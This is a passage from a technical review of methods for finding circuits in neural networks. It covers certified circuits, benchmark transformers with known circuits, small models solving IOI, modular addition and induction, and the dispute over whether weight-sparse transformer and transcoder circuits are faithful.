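A run deletes all r changed prompts with probability pʳ, and the changes then can't affect the search. The probability of selecting an edge can therefore fall by at most 1 − pʳ, which leaves it at or above one half. With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the guarantee covers a change to one prompt. Anani and colleagues report guarantees for up to 59 changes, but these require deleting about 99% of the prompts in each run.

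The paper's theorem is slightly stronger than this argument supports. It states that an edge certified for one dataset will also be certified for every dataset within r changes. Suppose the search always selects an edge unless one particular prompt is present. Without that prompt in the dataset, the edge appears in every run. If someone adds the prompt and p is 0.6, the edge appears in only 60% of runs. That is still a majority, but the method now abstains instead of certifying the edge.

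In GPT-2 small, the certified circuits were much smaller than ordinary EAP-IG circuits with the same perfect accuracy.

| Task | Edges kept, EAP-IG | Edges kept, certified | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 30.0% | 12.9% | 58% |
| Harder version of IOI | 20.0% | 12.5% | 38% |
| Greater-than | 4.0% | 1.0% | 75% |

Many edges in the ordinary circuits were therefore unnecessary for accuracy on these prompts. This is useful to know because EAP-IG's selections vary so much between samples, as Méloux and colleagues found. The smaller circuits may still not be minimal. The hand-found IOI circuit has only about 3% of the model's edges, although researchers tested it differently. Anani and colleagues also tuned p and τ for each task and reported the best setting.

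Anani and colleagues certify that the search would make similar choices on a slightly different dataset, so their method also certifies an idle edge if the search consistently selects it. The guarantee by Hadad and colleagues instead covers whether a fixed circuit continues to match the model when the input changes slightly.

### Whether the stable core is indispensable

An edge isn't indispensable if even one faithful circuit lacks it, and repeated searches are good at finding such circuits. In the four larger Pythia models, 52% to 79% of edges were missing from at least one other circuit for the same band, although the circuits worked equally well. None of those edges is indispensable for copying at that accuracy.

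An edge can appear in every run and still be replaceable. ACDC keeps whichever edge of an OR gate it tests last, so if the testing order never changes, every run keeps the same edge. The edges that survive a vote across runs are therefore better described as a "stable core" than an "indispensable core".

To test a stable edge, a researcher can ablate it in the full model and run the search again on what remains. If the second search finds a faithful circuit, the edge is replaceable. If it doesn't, the edge may be indispensable, or the search may have missed an alternative. When the faithfulness test is monotonic, the second search is unnecessary, because any edge whose removal makes the full model fail the test is indispensable.

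## Checking methods on small transformers whose mechanism is known

Repeating a search shows which edges it keeps selecting, but not whether the model uses them. To check that, researchers run the search on a model whose circuit they already know. They can compile a program into a transformer's weights, train a transformer to contain a chosen circuit, or train a model small enough that they can work out its mechanism by hand.

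### Compiling a program into a transformer

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler for RASP, a language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. An elementwise operation changes the value at each position separately, as an MLP block does. A select-aggregate operation picks out some positions and averages a value over them, as an attention head does.

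The main example in the Tracr paper computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input "xacx", the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Tracr represents the program as a graph, lists the values each variable can take, and translates each operation into an MLP block or an attention head. It then assigns these to layers, gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream, and writes out the weights. The residual stream has 14 dimensions, 12 of which hold the input. The first MLP block uses the 13th dimension to mark which tokens are "x", and the second attention layer averages the marks and writes the result to the 14th. The first attention layer and the second MLP block do nothing and are there only because the architecture alternates attention layers with MLP blocks.

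These idle layers make the model a simple test of minimality. If each layer counts as one node, along with the input and the output, there are six nodes and 15 possible edges. The program uses four of them:

- from the input to the first MLP block,
- from that block to the second attention layer,
- from the input to the second attention layer, which needs it to set its attention pattern,
- from the second attention layer to the output.

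A false positive is an edge that the search keeps but the program doesn't use, and it makes the circuit larger than necessary. A missed edge is one that the program uses but the search drops. For example, if the program uses 4 of the model's 15 edges and the search keeps 5 edges, 3 of them correct, the true positive rate is 3/4 and the false positive rate is 2/11.

The third edge in the list is easy to miss when the corrupted prompt has the same length as the clean one, because the positions are then the same and swapping the edge's value doesn't change the attention pattern. This may be one reason ACDC recovered compiled circuits perfectly with zero ablation but did poorly with corrupted values.

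Most methods have a threshold, and varying it traces a curve of true positive rate against false positive rate. The area under this curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen true edge ranks above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. When true edges are rare, a method can have a high AUROC and still include many idle edges. In GPT-2 small, a threshold that included the whole hand-found IOI circuit and only 5% of the other edges would add about 1,600 false edges, more than the circuit contains.

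A known circuit also may not be the smallest one. The Tracr compiler assigns operations to layers using heuristics that sometimes make the model larger than necessary, and it also compiles any unnecessary steps in the original program.

### Training a transformer to contain a circuit

Compiled models look very different from trained ones because most of their weights are zero and no two variables share a direction in the residual stream. To make more realistic models with known circuits, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained the 86 transformers in *InterpBench*. Of these circuits, 85 came from Tracr programs and one was a simplified version of the IOI circuit.

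Gupta and colleagues started from an earlier method called interchange intervention training, in which the researcher pairs each part of the known circuit with a part of the new transformer. During training, both models run on one input while a paired part takes its value from another input, and the loss penalises any difference between the two models' outputs. This method never swaps the values of unpaired parts, so those parts can end up contributing to the output. Their strict version also swaps these values and penalises any change in the output.

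For the 16 models in their main evaluation, Gupta and colleagues swapped one unpaired part at a time during strict training. This has the same weakness as a single knockout, since two unpaired parts could back each other up. For 69 models added later, they swapped a random half of the unpaired parts together, which they said was to discourage backups.

One of the 16 earlier models copies its input. Mean-ablating any single part outside its circuit changed at most 1% of its outputs, but ablating all of those parts together reduced its accuracy to 63%. Of the 14 models that choose between categories, only seven kept at least 90% accuracy when everything outside their circuits was ablated. The two models that output a number kept 53% and 0%, although the zero is partly due to a strict tolerance, and accepting errors of up to 0.25 instead of 0.05 raised it to 84%. Gupta and colleagues point out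 that ablating many parts at once can push a model into states it never normally enters, which is also a problem in ordinary models. Whatever the cause, several of these known circuits would fail a test of sufficiency, so if a search adds a part to one of them, the model may actually use that part.

### How the search methods scored

Gupta and colleagues compared ACDC on the 16 models with EAP, EAP-IG and two forms of subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over nodes or edges. The middle column gives the probability that a randomly drawn AUROC for ACDC is higher than a randomly drawn AUROC for the other method.

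| Method compared with ACDC | Probability that ACDC scores higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.91 | 0.00006 |
| Subnetwork probing, nodes | 0.74 | 0.0004 |
| EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 0.54 | 0.03 |

They conclude that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks, but a test on 16 models could easily miss a modest difference. Plain EAP did badly, possibly because training the models to perfect scores left them with very small gradients. This is the saturation problem that led to EAP-IG.

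A newer comparison ranks the methods differently. For the MIB benchmark, Mueller and colleagues trained an IOI model with a known circuit. The table shows each method's AUROC on that model and its CMD score (lower is better) for IOI in GPT-2 small.

| Method | AUROC, known circuit | CMD, GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| EAP, corrupted values | 0.73 | 0.03 |
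| EAP, mean values | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Learned mask over edges | 0.74 | 0.03 |

Exact patching gave the most faithful circuits in GPT-2 small, yet on the known circuit it ranked true edges below false ones 72% of the time. EAP with mean values found the known edges well but produced much less faithful circuits. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching ranked the edges poorly because it was too slow to run on many examples and because it measures each edge alone. The AUROC column comes from a single model, and random scores reached 0.44 instead of 0.5, so gaps of a few hundredths mean little. Still, the table is a reason not to treat faithfulness as a substitute for finding the right edges.

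Most of the newest methods lack this check. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes eight methods that three teams entered for circuit discovery on MIB. The results list no score on the known circuit for any of them, so the reported gains concern only faithfulness. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) extends InterpBench to train a program on some models with known circuits and test whether it can locate circuits in others. It uses 25 cases for cross-validation and holds out 16. It also notes that no established method produces a provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer.

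### How realistic the test models are

By some measures, InterpBench models resemble normally trained ones. On one task, Gupta and colleagues measured how far each model's weight distribution was from that of a normally trained transformer, and found a KL divergence of 0.16 for the InterpBench model and 6.87 for the compiled one. They also ran ACDC at many thresholds, ablated the parts it rejected, and recorded the remaining accuracy. The accuracies of InterpBench models correlated with those of normally trained models at 0.80, compared with 0.57 for compiled models.

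The InterpBench models differ from GPT-2 small in how much the output depends on each part of the circuit, which matters for claims about necessity. In 11 of the 16 InterpBench models, swapping the value of any one part of the circuit changed the output every time. When Gupta and colleagues ran the same kind of test on IOI in GPT-2 small, parts of the circuit found by hand had an average effect of only 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1. Parts outside the circuit averaged 0.009, and some of them had larger effects than some parts inside it. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the GPT-2 circuit is more spread out or more redundant. A method that can't handle redundancy could therefore do well on InterpBench and still fail on a language model.

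Each test model also runs just one algorithm, while a language model runs many at once. Bayat Makou and colleagues mention the wider concern that results on synthetic models may not carry over to natural ones. Gupta and colleagues reply that a method that fails on such simple models won't give faithful results on large ones. That argument is weak because plain EAP seems to have failed on InterpBench for a reason specific to how those models were trained, and it did much better on Mueller and colleagues' model.

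### Two heads that solve indirect object identification

A model can also be small enough to understand without a search. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained transformers from scratch on a symbolic version of IOI with a vocabulary of eight tokens: six names, a start marker and a middle marker. Each sequence consists of the start marker, two different names, one of those names again, and the middle marker. The model must then give the name that appeared only once. Every training batch contained all 60 possible sequences (6 × 5 × 2), so the accuracies below are for sequences the model had trained on.

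The models have no MLP blocks or layer normalisation. The heads in a layer split the residual stream's eight dimensions between them, so a second head adds no parameters. Without attention, the model gives each name a probability of one in six. With one head, it gives about one half to each of the two names in the sequence, only one of which is correct.

A simplified version of the problem shows why it is hard for one head. Suppose the head attends to the three names with fixed weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, and raises the logit of each name in proportion. For "John, Mary, John" the answer is Mary, which requires w₂ > w₁ + w₃. For "John, Mary, Mary" the answer is John, which requires w₁ > w₂ + w₃. These can't both hold, because adding them gives 0 > 2w₃ and attention weights can't be negative. If the head lowers the logits instead, the repeated name falls furthest, but both names end up below the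 four names that never appeared.

With two heads in one layer, the model got every sequence right. Adhikari compared each head's output with the directions for the right and wrong names. The first head's output was closest to the sum of the two directions, and the second head's was closest to the right name's direction minus the wrong name's. The table shows a worked example for "John, Mary, Mary" with made-up logits.

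| | John | Mary | Each absent name |
|---|---|---|---|
| First head, adding both names | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Second head, contrasting them | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The contributions to "Mary" cancel and those to "John" add up. After the softmax, "John" has a probability of 99% among the six names, compared with 45% from the first head alone.

The real mechanism must be messier than the one in the table, where the second head alone would pick "John" with a probability of 83%. If one head could do that, the one-head model should have been able to solve the task. Adhikari acknowledges that the second head's output also has components along the sum and along the right name. A single head could more easily attend to the third name and subtract it, giving 0 for "John", −3 for "Mary" and 0 for the rest. That output can't separate "John" from the absent names, so this version needs both heads.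 Adding the first head's output gives 3 for "John" and 0 for every other name, which raises the probability of "John" to 80%.

The second head also attended mostly to the third name when Adhikari replaced all the name embeddings with their average, so that only position could guide attention. He reports that, with normal embeddings, it attends to whichever of the first two names isn't repeated. In a one-layer model, that can be true only on average. The query comes from the middle marker and never changes, and each key depends only on a name and its position, so the ratio of attention between a given first and second name is the same whatever the third name is.

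### The same task with two layers

Adhikari also trained a model with two layers of one head each, which can compare the names directly. In the first layer, the third name has its own query and attends more to the earlier name that it doesn't repeat, which puts information about the right answer at the third position. In the second layer, the final position attends strongly to the third position and can read that information.

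To see how the second head uses the first layer's output, Adhikari subtracted that output from the head's queries, keys and values, one at a time. Accuracy fell by about 100% for queries (60 of the 60 sequences), 93% for values (56) and 27% for keys (16). These drops suggest that the layers interact mainly through queries and values, rather than queries and keys as stated in the paper's abstract. The near-zero accuracy for queries suggests that the subtraction pushed the model towards wrong answers, because a model that had only lost information would still be right sometimes.

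### The smallest model and the smallest circuit

"Minimal" in the title of Adhikari's paper refers to the smallest model that can learn a task. A researcher finds it by training networks of different sizes from scratch and seeing which succeed. Finding the smallest circuit inside a given model is a different problem, because the weights stay fixed.

In Adhikari's experiments on attention-only models with an eight-dimensional stream, two heads were enough, and training with only one head failed. The experiments don't directly show that the trained two-head model needs both heads, because Adhikari never removed one and measured the accuracy. That check would be easy, since two heads have only four subsets.

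The smallest circuit in a trained model can differ in size from the smallest model that can learn the task. A four-head model trained on the same sequences might spread the computation across its heads so that all four are necessary. Its smallest circuit would then have four heads, although a two-head model can learn the task. Training can also fail to find a solution that a small network can represent, so a large model could contain a circuit smaller than any model that learned the task from scratch.

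The two-layer model solves the task without the one-layer model's division of labour, and the one-layer model solves it without passing anything between layers. Neither mechanism is necessary for the task itself, so anyone who claims that a head is necessary has to say in which trained model.

### Two algorithms for modular addition

Modular addition is the best-known example of a task that small networks solve in different ways. It works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 5 + 9 = 2. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer did this. Zhong and colleagues then described a second method and named the two algorithms the "clock" and the "pizza".

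Both place each number on a circle. The clock algorithm adds the two angles, using products such as

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two points instead. On a 12-hour clock, 5 is at 150° and 9 is at 270°, so their midpoint lies in the direction of 210°. Doubling that gives 420°, which is the same as 60°, or 2 o'clock. The method fails when the numbers are opposite each other, like 2 and 8, because their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which has no direction. Networks avoid this problem by combining several circles on which the numbers are arranged in different orders.

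Zhong and colleagues found that transformers whose attention was fixed to be uniform tended to learn the pizza algorithm, since uniform attention can only average its inputs. Those with ordinary learned attention tended to learn the clock algorithm, and some networks ran both in parallel. But McCracken and colleagues argued in 2025 that the various solutions are all forms of one abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. Even if they are right, the networks still differ in their components and connections.

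### Induction circuits found from theory

Networks with the same design can also learn different circuits because they start from different weights. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) trained three-layer transformers with one head per layer on an induction task. An induction circuit needs two heads in different layers, so three such circuits are possible. Across several thousand runs, varying only two of the starting values was enough to change which circuit the network learned. They simplified the setting by confining training to seven directions in the space of weights.

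Those directions come from a theorem about tasks in which a model has to use short groups of tokens from its context. Under certain assumptions about the data and architecture, the theorem identifies a small subspace of the possible weights. If a model's weights start there, gradient descent on the average loss keeps them there. Each dimension of this subspace is a simple action, such as attending to the previous position or matching a token against one that an earlier head retrieved. Musat and colleagues don't prove that ordinary training leads into this subspace, but their experiments suggest that it does.

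They used it to find circuits for two-hop induction, in which the model follows a chain of two pairs. If the context contains "b c" and later "a b", and the prompt ends in "a", the answer is "c". The models had five layers with one head each and about 32 million parameters. The subspace has only 1,428 dimensions. There are four basic comparisons, and each further layer doubles the number of combinations of earlier heads that the query and the key can each draw on. The attention layers therefore have 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 dimensions, and the output has another 64.

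The search projects the trained weights onto these 1,428 directions. It then repeatedly removes the direction whose removal does the least harm, and stops when removing any remaining direction would push the harm past a set limit, so the result is locally minimal for that limit. Musat and colleagues applied the search to two trained models and divided the remaining directions into four "essential" ones, which a textbook induction circuit would contain, and some "aiding" ones.

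| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the trained model | 0.938 | 0.906 |
| After projection onto 1,428 directions | 0.953 | 0.906 |
| With the recovered circuit only | 0.922 (7 directions) | 0.844 (5 directions) |
| With the four essential directions only | 0.594 | 0.719 |

The projection did not reduce accuracy, so the subspace captured what these models had learned about the task. The second model's four essential directions form an interpretable algorithm. In layer 1, each position stores the token before it. In layer 2, the "b" in "a b" attends to a position that has stored "b" and copies "c" from there. In layer 3, the final "a" attends to the position that has stored "a", which is that same "b", and copies the "c" now stored there. The output layer then gives the answer. The first model's essential steps are in layers 1, 3 and 4, so the two models solve the task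 with different circuits.

In the first model, removing the three aiding directions reduces accuracy from 0.922 to 0.594. The main text describes their effect on accuracy as marginal, but the paper's appendix calls it much more than a slight refinement, which matches the table. If a researcher scored this search against the textbook circuit, these three directions would count as false positives, although the recovered circuit depends on them. The search removed directions one at a time, but seven directions have only 128 subsets, so a full check for subset-minimality would be easy.

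## Transformers trained with sparse weights and the dispute over their circuits

Researchers can also make circuits easier to find by changing how they train the model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained language models whose weights are almost all zero, without choosing any circuit in advance. They report circuits that are small, sufficient and necessary, which is the strongest recent claim of this kind. A replication later found that the same search can produce small circuits that don't reflect how the model works.

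### Training with almost all weights at zero

In an ordinary transformer, each neuron reads from and writes to every dimension of the residual stream, so even a circuit with few neurons can have thousands of connections. Gao and colleagues trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code, and after each training step they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually lowered the share of nonzero weights to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at many points in the model.

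In these circuits, a node is a single neuron, a single channel of a query, key or value, or the point where a layer reads from or writes to one channel (dimension) of the residual stream. An edge is one nonzero weight. The smallest MLP circuit, one neuron that reads one channel and writes to another, has three nodes and two edges.

The models were tested on 20 tasks, each with two possible continuations. In one task the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another it must remember whether a variable holds a set or a string, because Python adds to the two in different ways.

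### Learning which nodes to keep

For each task, Gao and colleagues trained a mask over the nodes. Each node has a number between −1 and 1, and the circuit includes the node if its number is positive. Every other node takes its average value over the training text. The search minimises

task loss + λ × (number of nodes kept),

where λ sets the price of a node. The choice to keep or drop a node is a step function, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere, so the backward pass uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. The same mask applies to every prompt and every position. Edge Pruning, by contrast, learns a mask over edges.

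The task loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct token. The target of 0.15 corresponds to a typical probability of about 86%. After training a mask, the researchers used bisection to find the number of nodes at which the circuit just reached this target. They also ran 256 pruning jobs for each pair of model and task to tune the search settings.

The paper calls the resulting circuits minimal, but bisection shows at most that they are quasi-minimal, since removing the last-ranked nodes makes the circuits miss the target.

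At any given task loss, the circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. When Gao and colleagues ablated only the circuit's nodes in the full model, performance on the task dropped severely. They removed all the nodes together, so the result doesn't show that each one is necessary. They also mention no matched control for this test.

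### The string-closing circuit

The simplest circuit that Gao and colleagues fully explain has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it closes strings. The prompt contains an opening bracket followed by a single or double quotation mark, and the model reads the two characters as one token.

1. In the first MLP block, two neurons convert the embedding of this token into values on two channels of the residual stream. One channel, the quote detector, is positive for both kinds of mark. The other, the quote type, is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
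2. In layer 10, an attention head uses the quote detector as its key. The query at the last position is always positive, so the head attends to the opening mark.
3. The head uses the quote type as its value, so it copies a positive number to the last position for a double mark and a negative number for a single one.
4. The output layer converts a positive number into a higher logit for the double closing mark, and a negative number into a higher logit for the single one.

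The total of 12 nodes is consistent with six in the MLP block (two reads, two neurons and two writes) followed by six in the attention head (two reads, a query, a key, a value and a write).

Gao and colleagues used ordinary training text to test the claim that the query is constant. Fixing the query at one value raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 for setting it to zero. A constant therefore preserves most of the query's effect on the loss, even outside this task.

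The two neurons, the query–key channel and the value channel have 41 edges to the rest of the network. The circuit uses only nine of them, so these parts may also contribute to other behaviours. The circuit's 12 nodes have only 4,096 subsets, so a researcher could test directly whether the circuit is subset-minimal.

### Reservations in the original paper

Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple, then explained them by hand. This took about a day per circuit and included removing nodes that the search had kept even though they hardly affected the loss, so the unedited circuits weren't even locally minimal in practice.

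The researchers also merged some nodes. In the task of deciding whether to close one list or two, the circuit stores the nesting depth on a single channel, which attention layers 2 and 3 both write to. The researchers removed layer 3's contribution and scaled up layer 2's to compensate. To justify this, they replaced layer 3's contribution in the full model with a linear function of layer 2's. This raised the loss by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when they removed the contribution entirely, so layer 3 seems mainly to amplify layer 2's signal.

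The simplified circuit is no longer a subset of the model, because no node in the model has the rescaled value. It also omits a part whose knockout does measurable harm. Gao and colleagues warn that merging nodes can hide separate functions, though they think the merging is harmless here. Their description of the circuit covers six channels and leaves out another 11 attention channels and 48 neurons.

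Their third reservation concerns mean ablation. Causal scrubbing, a stricter standard, requires that any two values of a node be interchangeable if they supposedly mean the same thing. It also requires that performance not suffer when a supposedly irrelevant node is replaced with any value it takes on training text. The circuits don't fully meet either requirement. Gao and colleagues still defend mean ablation because they expect putting a model in an unusual state to harm performance much more often than help it. If so, mean ablation would tend to make circuits look too large rather than too small.

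They also prefer mean ablation to patching between paired prompts. In the task about sets and strings, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so the parts that copy the name have similar values on both. Patching would make those parts look unnecessary, although the model needs them.

### A replication with a different conclusion

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the work on two-layer models trained on simple stories. "Unfaithful" means that a circuit doesn't reflect the computation in the full model, even if it performs the task. One model was dense, and in the other three between 1 in 64 and 1 in 500 weights were nonzero. The tasks were choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, choosing "him" or "her" in a simplified IOI task, and ending a sentence with a full stop or a question mark.

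The main result mostly held. Drori measured size in nodes instead of edges, and the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on both pronoun tasks. On the punctuation task, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable. Four more experiments tested whether the circuits matched the full model.

Drori changed the correct answers in the first task so that "is" had to follow a male name and "when" a female one, a rule that makes no sense in English. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, which corresponds to a typical probability above 95% for the assigned word. The original task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

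In the full model, a head involved in matching pronouns attends strongly from the last word to the name. The pruned circuit has no query or key nodes, so the same head attends equally to every position. The circuit can still do the task because the value nodes it keeps are active almost only on names. A researcher who read the circuit literally would wrongly conclude that the full model's head doesn't need to find the name.

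Some nodes change roles after pruning. One is active on male names in the full model but on female names, with the opposite sign, in the pruned model. At the last position, another distinguishes the gender of the first name only after pruning. A third separates questions from statements in the pruned model, but in the full model its value at the end of a sentence doesn't indicate which kind it was.

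**Different behaviour on new prompts.** Each prompt in the simplified IOI task names two people, and the pronoun must match the first person's gender. Drori trained the masks only on prompts where the two names had different genders. Two rules give the right answer on all such prompts, but they give different answers when both names have the same gender.

| First name | Second name | Match the first name | Opposite of the second name |
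|---|---|---|---|
| Leo | Mia | him | him |
| Mia | Leo | her | her |
| Leo | Peter | him | her |
| Mia | Rita | her | him |

The full model scored 89% on prompts with different genders and 81% on prompts with the same gender, so it must mostly use the first rule. Drori repeated the search 100 times with different random starts, and 77 runs reached a loss below 0.15. Many of the resulting circuits scored near zero on same-gender prompts, which means they followed the second rule. These circuits had passed the test used to find them, and their difference from the full model appeared only on prompts outside the training set.

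Drori also ablated each node alone and checked whether the circuit included the 20 nodes whose ablation did the most harm. Every circuit he examined did badly on this measure. He doesn't regard this as decisive, because the missing nodes were active on most text and may only supply a constant offset that later layers rely on.

### How optimising a mask can create a circuit

A mask can add behavior that the full model lacks, even though it leaves every weight unchanged, because removing nodes changes the combined effect of the rest. Suppose that after a male name, one node raises the logit of "is" by 4 and another lowers it by 4, so they cancel in the full model. A mask that keeps the first node and drops the second makes "is" a likely answer, although the full model never gives it.

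Gao and colleagues are probably right that ablating nodes at random seldom improves performance, but a search selects the rare combinations that do. There are about 2 × 10⁵⁷ ways to choose 30 nodes from 1,000, equivalent to roughly 190 yes-or-no choices. The nonsense task assigns one of two words to each of ten names, which takes only ten such choices. Not every selection of nodes gives a useful result, but the search has a great deal of freedom to fit a rule this simple. Drori cites earlier studies in which masks achieved good performance on vision tasks even in networks with random weights.

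Normalisation can also make a circuit seem sufficient, because it scales up whatever remains after an ablation. Suppose eight nodes each add 0.5 in the direction of the right answer, and the residual stream has length 20. After division by the length, the signal is 4/20 = 0.2. If a mask removes seven of those nodes and most of the rest of the stream, reducing its length to 2.5, the signal is 0.5/2.5, which is also 0.2, even though only an eighth of the original evidence for the answer remains.

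Drori tested this by fixing the divisors at their values in the full model, and the circuits became much larger at the same loss. On same-gender prompts, the new circuits followed the full model better in one sparse model but worse in a smaller one. Fixing the divisors therefore removes one way for a small circuit to look sufficient, but it does not solve the whole problem. Gao and colleagues' search also makes a similar adjustment when it rescales and shifts the circuit's final logits before measuring the loss. They write that it is unclear whether this is justified in general.

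Drori's critique also has limits. He removed nodes by setting them to zero because this gave smaller circuits than mean ablation, which would have required about 100 nodes for simple pronoun matching. He later wrote that mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits. A commenter who seems to belong to Gao's team had generally found that mean ablation gave smaller circuits. The same commenter found the evidence of changed roles very clear, was surprised by the normalisation results, and suggested training models without normalisation.

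The nonsense task is also easier to detect than a real error, because testing the full model first would show that it can't do the task. The search rewards correct answers rather than agreement with the model, so comparing the circuit's outputs with the full model's would also expose the problem. That comparison wouldn't have caught the wrong pronoun rule, which agreed with the model on the prompts used for pruning.

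Another commenter proposed a stricter ablation. After the search selects a circuit, a second optimisation looks for the combination of outside nodes whose removal does the most damage, and leaves the other outside nodes in place. This closely resembles Hadad and colleagues' stricter test, which lets outside nodes vary independently. The commenter recommends using the same removal pattern for a whole batch of prompts, because otherwise the second optimisation could exploit random noise to break a good circuit.

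Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed but does not conclude the same about sparse training. It remains open whether sparse models would still have much smaller circuits if the search also had to preserve the full model's computation.

### Pruned vision models

In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) corrected for two of these problems while studying vision transformers that sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Zhang trained the masks to match the model's own decisions instead of the correct labels. During ablation, each normalisation step divided by at least as much as it did in the full model, so it couldn't amplify the remaining nodes. Zhang also compared circuits only after trimming them to the same level of agreement with their own models.

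The sparse models came from pruning 70% or 90% of the weights of a trained dense model. Most were then trained a little further to recover accuracy. The table covers circuits for 100 classes in models whose further training used labels. The last column gives the agreement between circuit and model beyond chance (Cohen's kappa), with and without the limit on normalisation.

| Model | Circuit size, share of nodes | Share of remaining weights in the circuit | Agreement with the limit | Agreement without it |
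|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 15.0% | 22.8% | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| 70% of weights removed | 15.8% | 24.2% | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| 90% of weights removed | 15.8% | 24.9% | 0.74 | 0.70 |

The pruned models' circuits have slightly more nodes than the dense model's. They have far fewer weights, but only because the pruned models have fewer weights overall. In the model with 70% of its weights removed, the circuit uses 24.2% of the remaining weights. That is about 7% of the original number, less than a third of the 22.8% that the dense model's circuit uses. Counting only weights would make the circuits look three to nine times smaller, even though there are at least as many nodes to interpret.

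Without the limit on normalisation, agreement falls much more for the dense circuits than for the sparsest model's circuits. Comparing them at equal agreement then makes the sparsest model's circuits look smaller relative to the dense ones, so a fault in the search can produce the result researchers hope to find.

Even these sizes aren't minimal. On 20 classes, the dense model's circuits shrank from 20.6% to 7.5% of the nodes as the penalty per node rose fourfold. At each penalty, these circuits were matched to the pruned models' level of agreement. When Zhang compared circuits at equal agreement, those trained with a higher penalty needed 7.3 percentage points fewer nodes than those trained with a lower penalty and then trimmed. The ranking of models was more stable than the absolute sizes.

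Zhang then tested whether the circuits contain what each class depends on. After pruning 70% of the weights without further training, Zhang restored only those inside one class's dense circuit and measured how much of that class's log-probability recovered. Over all 100 classes, this recovered 93% of the loss. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or from random nodes recovered at most 42%. For the American alligator, pruning reduced accuracy from 92% to 48%, and restoring the circuit's weights returned it to 92%. This is good evidence that the circuit as a whole matters for its class.

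These results show that edge counts favour sparse models, but they don't contradict Gao and colleagues, whose models were sparse during training. Zhang suggests that such training can organise a computation around few connections, while pruning after training removes weights from a computation already organised differently. Drori's node counts suggest that the bias in edge counts doesn't fully explain why sparse language models have smaller circuits, but his search had the normalisation problem that Zhang corrected.

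### Transcoders that skip a step

Rewarding small explanations can also mislead researchers when they replace parts of a model instead of removing them. A cross-layer transcoder is a separate network trained to reproduce the outputs of a model's MLP blocks using a small number of active features. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute directly to the reproduced MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Researchers then trace circuits through these features instead of the original neurons.

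*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* gives an example in which a transcoder changes the number of steps. The original network takes four inputs, each 1 or −1, and computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d).

Its first layer has four neurons. One computes ReLU(a − b − 1), which is 1 when a is 1 and b is −1, and 0 otherwise. The second layer has one neuron, which adds the four results, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU. If both XORs are true, the sum is 2 and the output is 1. If only one is true, the output is 0.

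The transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 inputs but used no features at the second layer. Eight features at the first layer formed a lookup table. Four of them detected the input combinations that make the whole expression true and wrote the final answer directly. The other four handled cases where an XOR is false. A circuit traced through this transcoder would show two parallel one-step paths, one from the inputs to the XORs and one from the inputs to the answer. In the original network, cutting the connection between the layers destroys the answer, so the step missing from the traced circuit is necessary.

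The training objective favours this shortcut because it penalises active features. Once a feature is active at the first layer, writing to a second layer adds little to the penalty. In one common version, the penalty depends on the combined length of a feature's output vectors. Two vectors of length 1 then give a penalty of √2, about 1.41, while two separate features would give a penalty of 2.

The evidence from language models is less direct. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while transcoders that write only to their own layer had similar numbers in every layer. This fits the predicted shortcut, but nobody knows the true circuits in GPT-2 well enough to confirm it. An earlier article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on interpretability, described how a transcoder can use a different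 mechanism from the one in a small network that computes absolute values.

One commenter suggested testing the replacement on inputs other than 1 and −1, where a lookup table should fail. Georg Lange, replying for the transcoder study, agreed that such tests could also be useful in real language models. He added that they wouldn't settle the matter, because two methods of multiplication can give the same answer on every input and still use different steps.

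When researchers trace a single prompt, they usually make the replacement model match the original exactly by copying the attention patterns and normalisation values from the original run and adding a correction for the remaining error. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that without these aids, the replacement's top prediction matched the original's on only about half of the prompts tested. The exact match on one prompt is therefore weak evidence that the features follow the original model's own steps.

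### Testing one weight at a time

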